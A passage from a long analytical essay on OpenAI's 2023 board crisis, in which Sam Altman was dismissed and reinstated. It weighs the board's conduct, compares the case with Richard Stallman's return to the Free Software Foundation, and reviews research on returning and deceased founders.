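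The directors also discovered that Altman had privately promised his co-founders Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign if they both asked him to. All three men confirmed this to the magazine, though Brockman called the promise informal and Altman disputed that he had made it in exchange for the top job. Because the promise required both founders to ask, it was useless in 2023, when Brockman wanted Altman to stay.

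At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo about Altman and a separate one about Brockman. He opened the first by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. Sutskever sent the memos as disappearing messages, and he kept them from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

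Most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that Sutskever told the court in May 2026 that he had spent months gathering evidence. But he did not check much of it. He wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several employees, but he knew of no discussion among the directors about doing so. When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, he said it had not occurred to him.

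One of Sutskever's accusations against Altman now has better support. Murati testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board, and said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever had included what appears to be the same episode in his memo, without knowing whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review.

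### From November 16 to November 22

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The next day Altman was in Las Vegas for a Formula 1 race. Sutskever invited him to a video call and read out a short statement, according to *《紐約客》揭露OpenAI奧特曼的「絕地控心術」* (莊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New Yorker investigation.

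OpenAI (2023) announced the change that Friday and said it was looking for a permanent successor. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman's Removal*. The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned that afternoon.

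Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI but learned of Altman's dismissal only moments before the public did, according to Key4biz's *Altman, ceo di OpenAI, il ritratto del New Yorker*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could not find out what Altman had done. The investor Reid Hoffman said they had wondered about embezzlement or sexual harassment but found no sign of either.

Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" in his house. Brian Chesky, a co-founder of Airbnb, and the crisis manager Chris Lehane joined by phone and video, sometimes for hours a day. The investment firm Thrive Capital paused a deal in which employees had expected to sell some of their shares at a company valuation of $86 billion.

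OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting that happen would betray its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was entitled to hold that view as a director of a nonprofit. Sutskever could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but his answer that weekend was "definitely" no.

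The directors also considered merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership. They discussed this on a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei that Saturday or Sunday. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, and that the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

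By Sunday evening Murati had rehired Altman, and the directors were replacing her. They chose Emmett Shear, who had led the video-streaming site Twitch, and said in a statement that they stood by their decision to dismiss Altman. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between that evening and Monday morning. At about 2:30 a.m. she described the outlook as "very bad". She told him that the directors simply did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence and would not care if everyone quit.

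Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and Nadella offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Mediafax's *Sam Altman, descris de foști colaboratori drept „un mincinos cronic"* reports that about 700 of the 770 employees threatened to resign, while Field counts more than 750 names on their letter. Murati, who signed first, told Microsoft's chief technology officer on Monday morning that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed too.

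The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former Facebook executive, and Larry Summers, a former president of Harvard, joined. Altman had proposed these three directors in a text to Nadella, adding that Taylor would handle the investigation. The departing directors got the investigation into Altman's conduct that they had insisted on, and he did not regain his board seat until the following March, but he had helped choose the people who would oversee the investigation.

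### What Altman and Murati say

Altman denies being dishonest. At the trial he called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). When Musk's lawyer listed what former colleagues had said about him, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was unaware of it. He told Farrow and Marantz that the criticism came from his habit of avoiding conflict, which was strongest early in his career. That habit could explain why two executives might hear different things from him about how the company would run, but it less easily explains why he would tell the board that a safety panel had approved something when it had not.

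People on a call after the dismissal say that the directors pressed Altman to admit a pattern of deception and that he answered, "I can't change my personality." One director took this to mean he would keep lying. Altman does not recall the exchange and says he may have meant that he tries to unify people.

He has also said he was ready to accept the dismissal until others fought for him. His texts partly support this, as he offered on Sunday night to "just walk away" if that would help. He may have meant the offer and still wanted very much to win. According to his phone records, he spent over twelve hours a day on calls, and he was demanding that the directors who had moved against him resign.

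Murati stands by what she told the board and says her complaints were entirely about management. She also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, and had feared that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. These statements are consistent if she wanted the board to make Altman behave better, though the directors seem to have heard a case for removing him.

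Toner blames Murati for much of what followed. In her account, Murati would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make its decision look legitimate, and did not see that her own support would have made it look that way. Toner testified that Murati wanted to know how the wind was blowing before she took a side, but "didn't realize that she was the wind". But the board could have asked Murati whether she would defend the decision in front of the staff, and waited to dismiss Altman until she agreed.

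### Why legal power was not enough

The share sale gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty. Suppose an employee's shares are worth $1 million if he returns and $300,000 if he doesn't. If the letter raises the chance of his return from 40% to 80%, the expected value of those shares rises by $280,000, from $580,000 to $860,000, even if the employee dislikes him.

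Some of the signatories surely cared about more than money. Sutskever signed even though he had written the case for dismissal himself. He held shares, but testified that he was not worried about losing them that weekend. Loyalty to Altman, fear of collapse and the value of the shares were all reasons to sign, so nobody can tell from the letter how much each contributed. Signing was also a much smaller commitment than resigning, and nobody knows how many of the 700 would have left.

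Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and OpenAI's staff made the employees' threat to leave believable. Without it, Altman would have needed to raise money, find computing power and hire people one at a time, while the employees who followed him went without pay. The board might have had several weeks to explain itself instead of a weekend. The offer also undercut the purpose of the dismissal. If most of the staff had moved, Altman would have led many of the same people at Microsoft, with no nonprofit board above him.

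The directors made this worse by saying so little. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, concludes that they came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. They have not fully explained their silence, but Murati may have been part of the reason. Much of their evidence had come from her, and publishing the screenshots would have exposed her. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team that her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision.

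Publishing the evidence might not have made Altman's dismissal last. According to The New Yorker's reporters, neither Sutskever's documents nor a separate collection of Dario Amodei's contained a single decisive proof, but both described many smaller deceptions, each of which a reader could shrug off. Much of this material was public by mid-2026, and Altman still has his job. That is only weak evidence about 2023, since the board is different now and the company is worth far more. But directors who had lived through the events would find the case against him much more convincing than employees reading it for the first time.

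The lack of a successor probably hurt the board most. An interim chief executive who supported the dismissal could have explained it to the staff, reassured Microsoft and kept the company running. The board chose Murati, who rehired Altman within two days. Shear, who replaced her, had no conflicting loyalty to Altman, but he was an outsider whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and the staff were already in revolt when he took over. The Anthropic talks also suggest that the directors were still looking for a plan after dismissing Altman.

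After Sutskever changed sides, the board could still legally have kept Altman out. With Altman and Brockman gone, it had four directors, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were a majority. But Sutskever was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI, so once he joined the revolt, none of the other three could speak to the staff as a colleague.

He had not expected the revolt. One published account claimed that he thought employees would cheer, but he testified that he had expected them not to feel strongly either way.

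### Founders who stayed out

Travis Kalanick, the co-founder of Uber, resigned as its chief executive in 2017 after investors pressed him to go, citing concerns about his ethics. At OpenAI, the investors sided with the founder. A board may find it much easier to make a dismissal last when investors want the founder gone, because he then can't easily take his staff and start again with their money.

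Musk's departure from OpenAI is the nearest nonprofit comparison, although he resigned after a struggle for control rather than being dismissed. Altman testified that Musk wanted total control of any for-profit company OpenAI created and promised to reduce that control over time. Altman doubted that he would, having seen that leaders of successful startups rarely give up control. Musk did not get the control he wanted, and he left the board in 2018.

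Altman suggested that Musk resigned because he had lost confidence in OpenAI. He also testified that the departure improved morale, since Musk had demotivated important researchers by ranking their accomplishments. Altman was Musk's opponent in court, so his account may be one-sided. Still, OpenAI kept most of what it needed when Musk left. He did not run it day to day, the other founders stayed, and no partner offered to hire everyone on his behalf.

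Earlier attempts to remove Altman failed for a different reason. At Loopt, the location-sharing startup he founded as a student, senior employees twice asked the board to replace him. One director reportedly answered that it was "Sam's company". Other employees were very loyal to him. He kept the job until another firm bought Loopt in 2012.

Altman led Y Combinator but had not founded it. In 2018, several partners complained about him to Paul Graham, one of the firm's founders. Altman left the following year. He says nobody fired him, and Graham has disputed The New Yorker's account of the departure. If the complaints did contribute, the partners had the advantage of being able to take them to a founder whose authority at the firm did not depend on Altman.

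In 2023 neither the investors nor the staff supported OpenAI's directors. Investors backed Kalanick's opponents, and the people who ran the organisation backed Musk's. Loopt's unhappy employees did not have the support of the board, which had the formal power to act. These cases suggest that people who want to remove a founder need formal authority and the support of either the investors or most of the senior staff.

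A few cases can't establish that as a rule, especially since quiet attempts seldom become public. A careful board might learn from its investors that they would back the founder and never hold a vote, and nobody would count that as a failed dismissal.

### Was the board wrong, unprepared or bound to lose?

The best evidence that the directors were wrong to dismiss Altman is a review by the law firm WilmerHale for the new board. Good Morning America (2024) reports that the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and went through more than 30,000 documents. They found that the dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or finances.

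According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" but also that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Some headlines about the summary went further. Directors can reasonably dismiss a chief executive even when the executive's conduct does not require it. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and had not anticipated the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Fried and Reiter count the episode among the harms that unaccountable guardians can cause, but on these findings the directors' main fault was misjudging the consequences.

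The evidence that the board was unprepared is stronger. WilmerHale found that it had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling important partners beforehand, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer its concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

The four directors who dismissed Altman had a reason to hurry. If they had interviewed six employees about him, and each had a 10% chance of telling him, the chance of him finding out would have been about 47%. He could then have blocked the dismissal by winning over just one of the four.

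A temporary suspension might have avoided much of this problem. The directors could have put Altman on leave, announced an independent investigation, and interviewed everyone openly. Employees would have had a reason to wait, and Microsoft would have had less reason to hire him at once. Altman could still have campaigned from home, and he might have refused to cooperate. But the directors would have done better to start with an investigation, because they ended up demanding one as a condition of leaving, when they no longer controlled it.

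When OpenAI's old board dismissed Altman, it held no open inquiry, gave no detailed explanation, and had no chief executive who would defend the decision. Some people conclude that no board could have won, given how much OpenAI depended on its staff, its investors and Altman's ability to persuade both, but they give too little weight to what the board failed to try. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, sees little chance of another such dismissal, partly because the new directors press the company harder for returns.

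Even a well-prepared board might have lost. The three directors who held out could have kept Altman out of OpenAI, but they could not have stopped him from working on AI elsewhere. Once Microsoft had made its offer, holding out might have left the nonprofit in control of a company without staff while the work continued somewhere it had no say. Toner's argument that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission is much stronger if the staff scatter than if they move to Microsoft together.

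The directors most likely had good grounds for distrust but prepared badly. It is less clear whether dismissal was the right response, because Murati did not want it, and she knew the company far better than the independent directors and had seen much of the conduct herself.

### The missing documents

Records of the reviews that Altman allegedly misdescribed would help most. If OpenAI's lawyers cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board, Murati was mistaken about one of the most serious accusations against Altman. If they did not, and Altman knew it, the directors' distrust did concern safety, however the review described it. The approvals that Toner asked for in 2022 would test the earlier accusation in the same way.

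OpenAI has published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that six people close to the inquiry told The New Yorker it seemed designed to limit transparency. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but said he was too removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity. Altman believes that every director who joined after his return received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Some directors told the magazine that the doubts might require another investigation.

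Sutskever's memo about Altman had not been published in full when Farrow and Marantz described it in April 2026. His memo about Brockman was still with lawyers when he testified, and Musk's side complained that it had never received a copy. The published extracts of his deposition also leave out his answer when Musk's lawyer asked why the board had agreed to resign and bring Altman back.

No document is likely to show how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. Signed job contracts, if any exist, would be better evidence than the letter, but the board gave in before most employees had to choose.

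## What changes when a founder returns

Sam Altman was out of his job for less than five days. Most chief executives who return to a company have been away for years, and boards usually call them back because a successor has got into trouble.

In *Boomerang CEOs*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Travis Howell and colleagues studied 167 cases of chief executives returning to companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares, between 1992 and 2017. They compared these executives with more than 6,000 others from the same index and period. Annual share performance was 10.1% lower on average under the returning chief executives. If the gap is 10.1 percentage points, $100 invested in a company that would otherwise have gained 8% a year would be worth about $94 after three years instead of $126.

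Most of the founders who returned did even worse. Founders made up only 4% of the chief executives in the sample but 44% of those who returned, or about 73 people. The researchers think founders often lack the administrative skills that a large company in trouble needs. Howell adds that returns went especially badly in fast-changing industries, where a former chief executive's knowledge goes out of date sooner.

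Boards recall founders anyway because a founder already knows the business and is familiar to staff and investors. The board often has nobody else ready, which Howell described to Fortune (2020) as "a failure of CEO succession planning".

A company that recalls its founder is often in trouble already, so its shares might have done badly under anyone. Fortune (2023) reports that figures from the data firm Insightia support this explanation, and discloses that Insightia's owner is a sponsor. But Howell and colleagues found the same gap when they compared returning chief executives with newcomers boards hired in a crisis.

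That comparison answers most of the objection, but not all of it, because some crises are worse than others. Shares in the department-store chain J.C. Penney jumped when it dismissed its chief executive, then tumbled when it announced that his predecessor, Mike Ullman, would return. The researchers take Ullman's return as a sign that the company had no one else to turn to. If investors thought so too, part of the fall reflected how bad things already were.

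Most of the founders in the study did not rescue their companies when they returned, but the return that most people remember is Steve Jobs's, because it ended so well. Apple forced Jobs out in 1985, and he came back when it was close to collapse and helped make it one of the largest companies in the world. Far fewer people remember that Steve Ells returned to lead the restaurant chain Chipotle in 2016 and gave up the job a year later. Anyone who judged by the returns they could name would therefore expect founders to rescue their companies.

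These results are only weakly relevant to OpenAI. Altman was gone for five days, so little of what he knew could have gone out of date. The study also measured share prices, not whether a board could still overrule the person it had brought back. A dispute at a software charity is more relevant to that question.

### Richard Stallman and the Free Software Foundation

Richard Stallman founded the Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that anyone may use, study, change and share. He resigned as its president and as a director on September 16, 2019, after emails were published about an MIT academic linked to the Jeffrey Epstein scandal, according to April's *Richard Stallman Is Back On the Board Of the Free Software Foundation*. Stallman also gave up a visiting post at MIT over his comments on the matter. He remained head of the GNU Project, a long-running effort to write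 free software, according to Hacker Public Radio's *FSF and RMS on election of Richard Stallman*. He so kept much of his standing in the movement while he was off the board.

On March 21, 2021, Stallman told the audience at LibrePlanet, the foundation's annual conference, that he was a director again. He did not directly mention the events that had led him to resign.

The FSF had not prepared its allies for Stallman's return. Its independent European sister organisation, FSFE, learned of it from Stallman's announcement and complained in its *Statement on Richard Stallman rejoining the FSF board* (2021) that the return came "without any message of remorse or willingness to change". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the election was secretive and that the FSF's staff and supporters had heard about it so late. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) could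 say only that the FSF had not denied Stallman's statement. On April 12, the FSF's directors published their own statement on the election, 22 days after Stallman had announced the result.

After Richard Stallman returned to the Free Software Foundation, sponsors withdrew and the management team resigned, according to Prakash (2021), in *FSF Affirms that RMS is not Going Anywhere, Come What May*. Stallman apologised, and the foundation kept him. He also had many supporters. It's FOSS's *FSF Reveals How Stallman Was Re-elected and What Lies Ahead* describes individuals signing open letters on both sides, while the Debian project, whose volunteers maintain a free operating system, voted to issue no statement.

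Some critics cared as much about how Stallman was reappointed as about Stallman himself. In *On the reappointment of Richard Stallman* (2021), KDE e.V., the association behind a family of free desktop programs, described its own process for changing directors as participatory and transparent and doubted that the FSF's met the same standard.

Within weeks of the return, the FSF published a preliminary statement on its governance and an update on work to improve it, and welcomed an employee, Ian Kelling, to a staff seat on the board. A staff director can warn other employees before another surprise and make the board hear their objections. But one vote seldom changes a result, and the FSF did not reopen the decision that had caused the trouble.

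OpenAI's directors gave way when staff and a major funder turned against them, while the FSF's directors held out despite facing the loss of their managers and some of their sponsors. Money probably explains part of the difference, since a campaigning charity can shrink and carry on, but an AI company that loses its engineers and computing power has very little left. Another reason is that the FSF's directors were defending a founder they had chosen to bring back. The founder won in both organisations, although at the FSF many of the people who usually hold a board to account opposed him.

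### How OpenAI rebuilt its board

Altman proposed the first new board himself, consulting Microsoft as he did so. Its members were Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, who stayed on from the old board.

GeekWire describes the text messages, which became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, objected to two candidates because of their ties to competitors. Brad Smith, the company's president, thought choosing Summers was too risky because he was "so mercurial". Altman was unenthusiastic too, but asked whether Microsoft's executives could accept the plan. Nadella asked to call Summers that night. Nadella also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

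Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that OpenAI's board could have ignored the suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, but the old directors were bargaining with a founder whom Microsoft had offered to hire along with his staff, so Microsoft's preferences mattered more than an ordinary outsider's. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. When Altman returned, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would also have a non-voting observer on the board.

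On March 8, 2024, OpenAI appointed Desmond-Hellmann, the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, to its board. Altman rejoined the same day, bringing the board to seven members. Summers resigned in November 2025 after his correspondence with Jeffrey Epstein became public.

Simo moved from OpenAI's board into its management. In 2025 Altman recruited her to run the company's products and business, according to eWeek's *Fidji Simo Leaves Full-Time OpenAI Role*. She may not have planned this when she joined the board, but within about a year and a half she had gone from overseeing Altman to being his deputy. One of Anthropic's trustees later made a similar move, taking a senior post at that company.

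### What the review settled

OpenAI rehired Altman first and investigated afterwards. Taylor and Summers, the two directors in charge of the inquiry, hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023, and the review ended three months later. Altman ran the company throughout. If the lawyers had found that he should go, the directors would have had to dismiss him again and face the same employees and investors who had just forced his return. That made it hard to act on a finding against him, however honestly the lawyers worked.

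The committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman. OpenAI said the board had unanimously concluded that they were the right leaders. According to the published summary, the old directors' public statement about Altman's lack of candour accurately set out their decision and the reasons for it. This means they were honest about why they acted, but it doesn't establish that Altman had misled them.

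OpenAI published a few paragraphs about the inquiry, which Tech Brew reports never produced a written report. Such a report would settle a disagreement about what the lawyers examined. thezvi understands The New Yorker's reporting to mean that they concentrated on narrow claims of possible crimes. OpenAI's summary describes a wider inquiry that also covered management and governance problems, including some that people had raised with the old board and others that the lawyers found themselves.

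The new board also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, created a committee on the mission and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline addresses a weakness from 2023, when much of the evidence against Altman reached the directors through disappearing messages from one frightened colleague. It will help only if employees believe the directors who read the reports would act on them.

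### Who left, and why

Ilya Sutskever, who had written the case against Altman and then signed the letter asking for his return, left OpenAI in May 2024. Altman had told staff that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue working there. Jan Leike, who led safety research with Sutskever, left the same month and complained publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

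Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who had briefly replaced Altman, left that autumn. According to The Verge Today, Helen Toner, a director who had voted to dismiss him, later testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. Of the five people who had done most to bring about the dismissal, only D'Angelo was still at OpenAI by the end of 2024.

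Altman's return clearly caused some of these departures. Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley lost their board seats as part of the settlement. Sutskever's departure from the company is harder to separate from his part in the dismissal, but a chief scientist who had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying could not easily go on working for him. The reason for Murati's departure is less clear, because she had helped to bring Altman back, returned to her old post and stayed for about ten months. Leike had not been on the board, and his complaint about products might have been the same under any chief executive trying to sell ChatGPT to hundreds of millions of people.

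Hundreds of OpenAI employees had threatened to leave if Altman's dismissal stood, and when he returned he told the staff that the company had not lost a single employee. His return therefore probably reduced the number of departures, but made it more likely that the people who doubted him would be among those who left. The second effect matters more for a board that relies on insiders to learn what a founder is doing.

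The journalists Palazzolo and Efrati reported in late 2024 that Altman had consolidated his power while Brockman was on sabbatical. They wondered whether the two could coexist when Brockman returned.

### Greg Brockman's wider role

Brockman has since taken over much of the company's daily management. He was already responsible for computing infrastructure, and in May 2026 he formally took on product strategy too, after filling in while Simo was on medical leave (The Indian Express' *OpenAI looks to bring ChatGPT, Codex under one product team*). Simo stepped down in July because of a chronic illness, and OpenAI divided her duties among Brockman and two other executives. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, began reporting to Brockman.

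In August, Brockman called Dresser to say her time at OpenAI was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. She had been in the job for eight months. Brad Lightcap, the former chief operating officer, announced his departure the same week. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described a wave of senior departures within about a month, which included the heads of ethics and of safety systems.

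OpenAI explains the departures by saying that it is changing and needs different leaders. Brockman said that the way it deploys its technology was changing rapidly and that Dresser's successor would turn its lessons into "repeatable execution". Mint reports that he also told CNBC that OpenAI's departures get more scrutiny than other companies' because it attracts so much public attention. He said leaders had changed from one era to the next, but "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant". An unnamed source described the exits to Axios as an overdue clearing out of weak managers.

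This account is plausible, because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses, and companies in that position often replace executives. The 2023 return was necessary for Brockman's present role, since otherwise he and Altman would probably have gone to Microsoft. But his job grew nearly three years and several reorganisations later, so the return explains only why he was available.

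He has gained this authority without a seat on either of OpenAI's boards. The old directors removed him from the board in 2023, and the new directors reinstated only Altman. A founder can therefore gain power over a company even while its board denies them a vote.

### Would a second dismissal be harder?

Dismissing Altman again would be easier under the formal rules. In 2023, the dismissal needed the votes of all four directors who backed it. OpenAI's board now has nine members, assuming nobody has left since July 2026, so five of the other eight directors could dismiss him even if the remaining three refused.

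Today's directors can also learn from the old board's mistakes, and several have run large organisations. If they wanted to remove Altman, they would probably do it more competently than the old board did.

The current directors may be much less likely to want to dismiss Altman. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation, says that his allies now fill the board. That overstates the case, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and Nadella suggested Desmond-Hellmann. But none of the current directors joined after a search that excluded both Altman and the people he had proposed, because the first three directors after Altman's return chose the next ones.

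Finding a successor looks harder as well. Murati and Simo have both gone, and the executive with the widest authority is Brockman, who resigned within hours of Altman's last dismissal. If he resigned again, the board would lose both the chief executive and the person running products, sales and infrastructure on the same day. But Brockman could probably run the company without Altman if the two fell out, so his loyalty now matters to the board about as much as Murati's did.

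Employees and investors also learned from the reversal that a revolt can work. Someone who expects a dismissal to fail has good reason to back the founder early and no reason to be seen helping the board. This effect comes most directly from the founder's return, whereas OpenAI's growth would have made any dismissal riskier anyway. Its valuation rose from $86 billion to $157 billion during 2024 alone, and the people who gained from that would have been nervous about any sudden change in leadership.

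### What a board could ask for first

A board has the most bargaining power over a returning founder just before it agrees to the return. OpenAI's departing directors used theirs to get an investigation, but apparently not a promise to publish the results. Three conditions would have better protected the board's authority.

| Condition | OpenAI | Free Software Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings of an inquiry | Partly: a short summary, after the return | No: a statement on the election, 22 days after the announcement |
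| Make the founder wait for a board seat | Yes: 107 days, though Altman was chief executive throughout | No: Stallman returned straight to the board after 18 months away |
| Keep the founder out of choosing new directors | No: Altman proposed the first three | Unclear: critics called the election secretive |

Publishing the findings matters most, because it lets employees and outsiders judge the founder for themselves and makes it harder for later directors to forget what the inquiry found. A board would have to protect the people who gave evidence, some of whom would say less if they expected a newspaper to print their words. It could remove their names and still say whether the founder had misled anyone, about what, and how the investigators knew.

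Delaying a returning founder's board seat does little by itself. Altman couldn't vote as a director while the board was judging him, but he regained the rest of his power on his first day back. A stronger condition would have made him interim chief executive until the review was finished, leaving the board a real decision about whether to confirm him. Altman might have refused, since he had an offer from Microsoft, and investors would have disliked three months of doubt. The condition would be more realistic at an organisation whose founder has no comparable alternative.

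OpenAI did worst at choosing directors. The old board could have insisted on picking its replacements from a list that neither Altman nor Microsoft had drawn up. That would have taken time the board thought it didn't have, so a better plan is to name reserve directors years before any crisis. At the FSF, the existing directors were bringing back Stallman, a former colleague, and the comparable protection would have been to tell staff and supporters before the vote that he was a candidate.

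Nobody knows whether these conditions work. A researcher could start with the roughly 73 returning founders in Howell's data, record which boards set conditions, and check whether directors who had opposed the founder were still on the board two years later, whether the board ever overruled the founder, and how the second term ended. Strong boards would be more likely both to set conditions and to stand up to founders later, which could make useless conditions look effective. Cases in which a court, a regulator or an old bylaw imposed the conditions would be stronger evidence.

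The best evidence that OpenAI's new directors can overrule Altman would be a record of them refusing him something he badly wanted. The company didn't push back on the safety committee's two requests to delay a model, so those requests don't show what would happen if Altman resisted.

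## What happens when founders leave, or stay on behind a successor

Altman and Stallman both returned to their organisations after leaving. When a founder leaves for good, the people who remain soon learn how much the organisation depended on that person. They may not learn this for years if the founder hands over the top job but stays as chair or adviser, because the successor never has to manage alone.

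Boards are often told to make a clean break with a departing founder. Research on companies partly supports this advice, while research on nonprofits partly contradicts it. Nearly all of this research measures finances, growth or how long successors stay, so it is only indirect evidence of whether an organisation keeps to its purpose.

### When founders lose the top job

In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Wasserman found that founders who do well are often replaced sooner. He traced 202 internet companies up to when a second chief executive took over from the founder. The chance of a handover rose sharply when the company finished developing its product, and again when it raised a round of money from outside investors. This is probably because selling a product takes different skills from building one, and because new investors gain votes and may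 prefer an experienced manager.

Founders may be more likely to stay in charge at AI companies. Eckhardt, Junkunc and Li (2018) found this pattern across several industries where the top managers had more specialised technical knowledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have finished many products and raised many rounds of funding, and co-founders still run both.

Poor performance can also lead to a change of leader. NC State's *Reduced Performance Triggers Turnover for Nonprofit Executives* describes a study of 998 American nonprofits, in which those with falling spending were more likely to look for a new executive.

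Founder control looks better than it is when boards replace founders after failure, and worse than it is when they replace them after success. A researcher who combines both kinds of case can't be sure of the direction of the error.

### What founders' deaths reveal

Some economists study companies whose founders died, because neither the board nor the founder chooses when a death happens, and the death usually has little to do with how the business was doing. If those companies then fall behind similar ones whose founders lived, the loss of the founder is the most likely cause.

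In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) applied this idea to companies that started in Norway between 1999 and 2007. They defined an entrepreneur as anyone who owned more than half the shares at the start. Of the 16,127 such companies with at least one employee, 205 had an entrepreneur who died before the end of 2010. The entrepreneurs who died were older on average, so Becker and Hvide matched each of their companies with a similar one that started in the same year.

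They then compared how much each group changed. Suppose average sales fall from $1 million to $700,000 at the companies that lost a founder and rise from $1 million to $1.1 million at the matched companies. The estimated effect of the death is a $400,000 reduction in average sales, because the first group would presumably have grown like the second without it.

Founders' deaths cut the companies' survival by about 25% and doubled their chance of going bankrupt. Four or five years later the companies showed no sign of catching up, though Becker and Hvide had expected them to recover after an initial dip. The damage was greater in industries with more highly educated founders, more research spending and faster growth.

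A sudden death would disrupt any company. To separate that disruption from the loss of the founder, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their companies with the deaths of those who had not. The founders' deaths did much more harm. Before the death, the companies had not been doing worse than the companies they were matched with, which is evidence against the possibility that a dying founder had neglected the business for years.

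The estimates have changed a good deal as the research has grown. Lien's *Dead Founders* (2008) summarised an early paper by Hvide that found almost no harm from a founder's death and suggested founders were quite replaceable as managers. The 2015 paper found large effects, except in the largest fifth of companies, where it found none. A later version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022), covered nearly 1,500 deaths and found that larger startups lost about 60% of their sales on average.

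Part of the change may come from how a founder was defined. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, the later version covered 73,000 companies and counted anyone who had owned at least 10% at the start. The later version also found lasting damage at companies more than eight years old, whereas the 2015 paper had found weaker effects after seven years. The harm was smaller when the founder had provided money but did not work at the company.

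Even the larger companies in this research were small. In the 2015 paper, a company with nine employees was large enough to rank in the top fifth by size. The results are therefore more relevant to a new safety nonprofit with a dozen researchers than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

Older evidence from big companies points the other way. Becker and Hvide cite a 1985 study of senior managers' deaths at 53 listed American companies, in which share prices fell on average when a chief executive died but rose when the chief executive was also the founder. Investors may have thought that these founders had stayed too long, or that a takeover had become easier. A rise in the share price would not be reassuring if the founder had been the person refusing to sell a dangerous product.

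A death also differs from a resignation because a founder who resigns can still advise the successor, or can start a rival and hire away staff. The group that left OpenAI started a rival, Anthropic, and hired away OpenAI staff. Research on founder deaths could therefore underestimate the damage when a founder leaves to compete, and overestimate it when a founder leaves on good terms.

Young companies depend on their earliest employees as well as their founders. *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023) studied the premature deaths of non-founders who had joined American startups in their first year. The death of one of these employees reduced the company's employment and revenue for at least ten years, while the death of someone who had joined later did only slight, temporary harm. A board that plans for the loss of its chief executive may therefore also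 need to plan for the loss of the company's first ten researchers.

### Does losing a founder make an organisation change?

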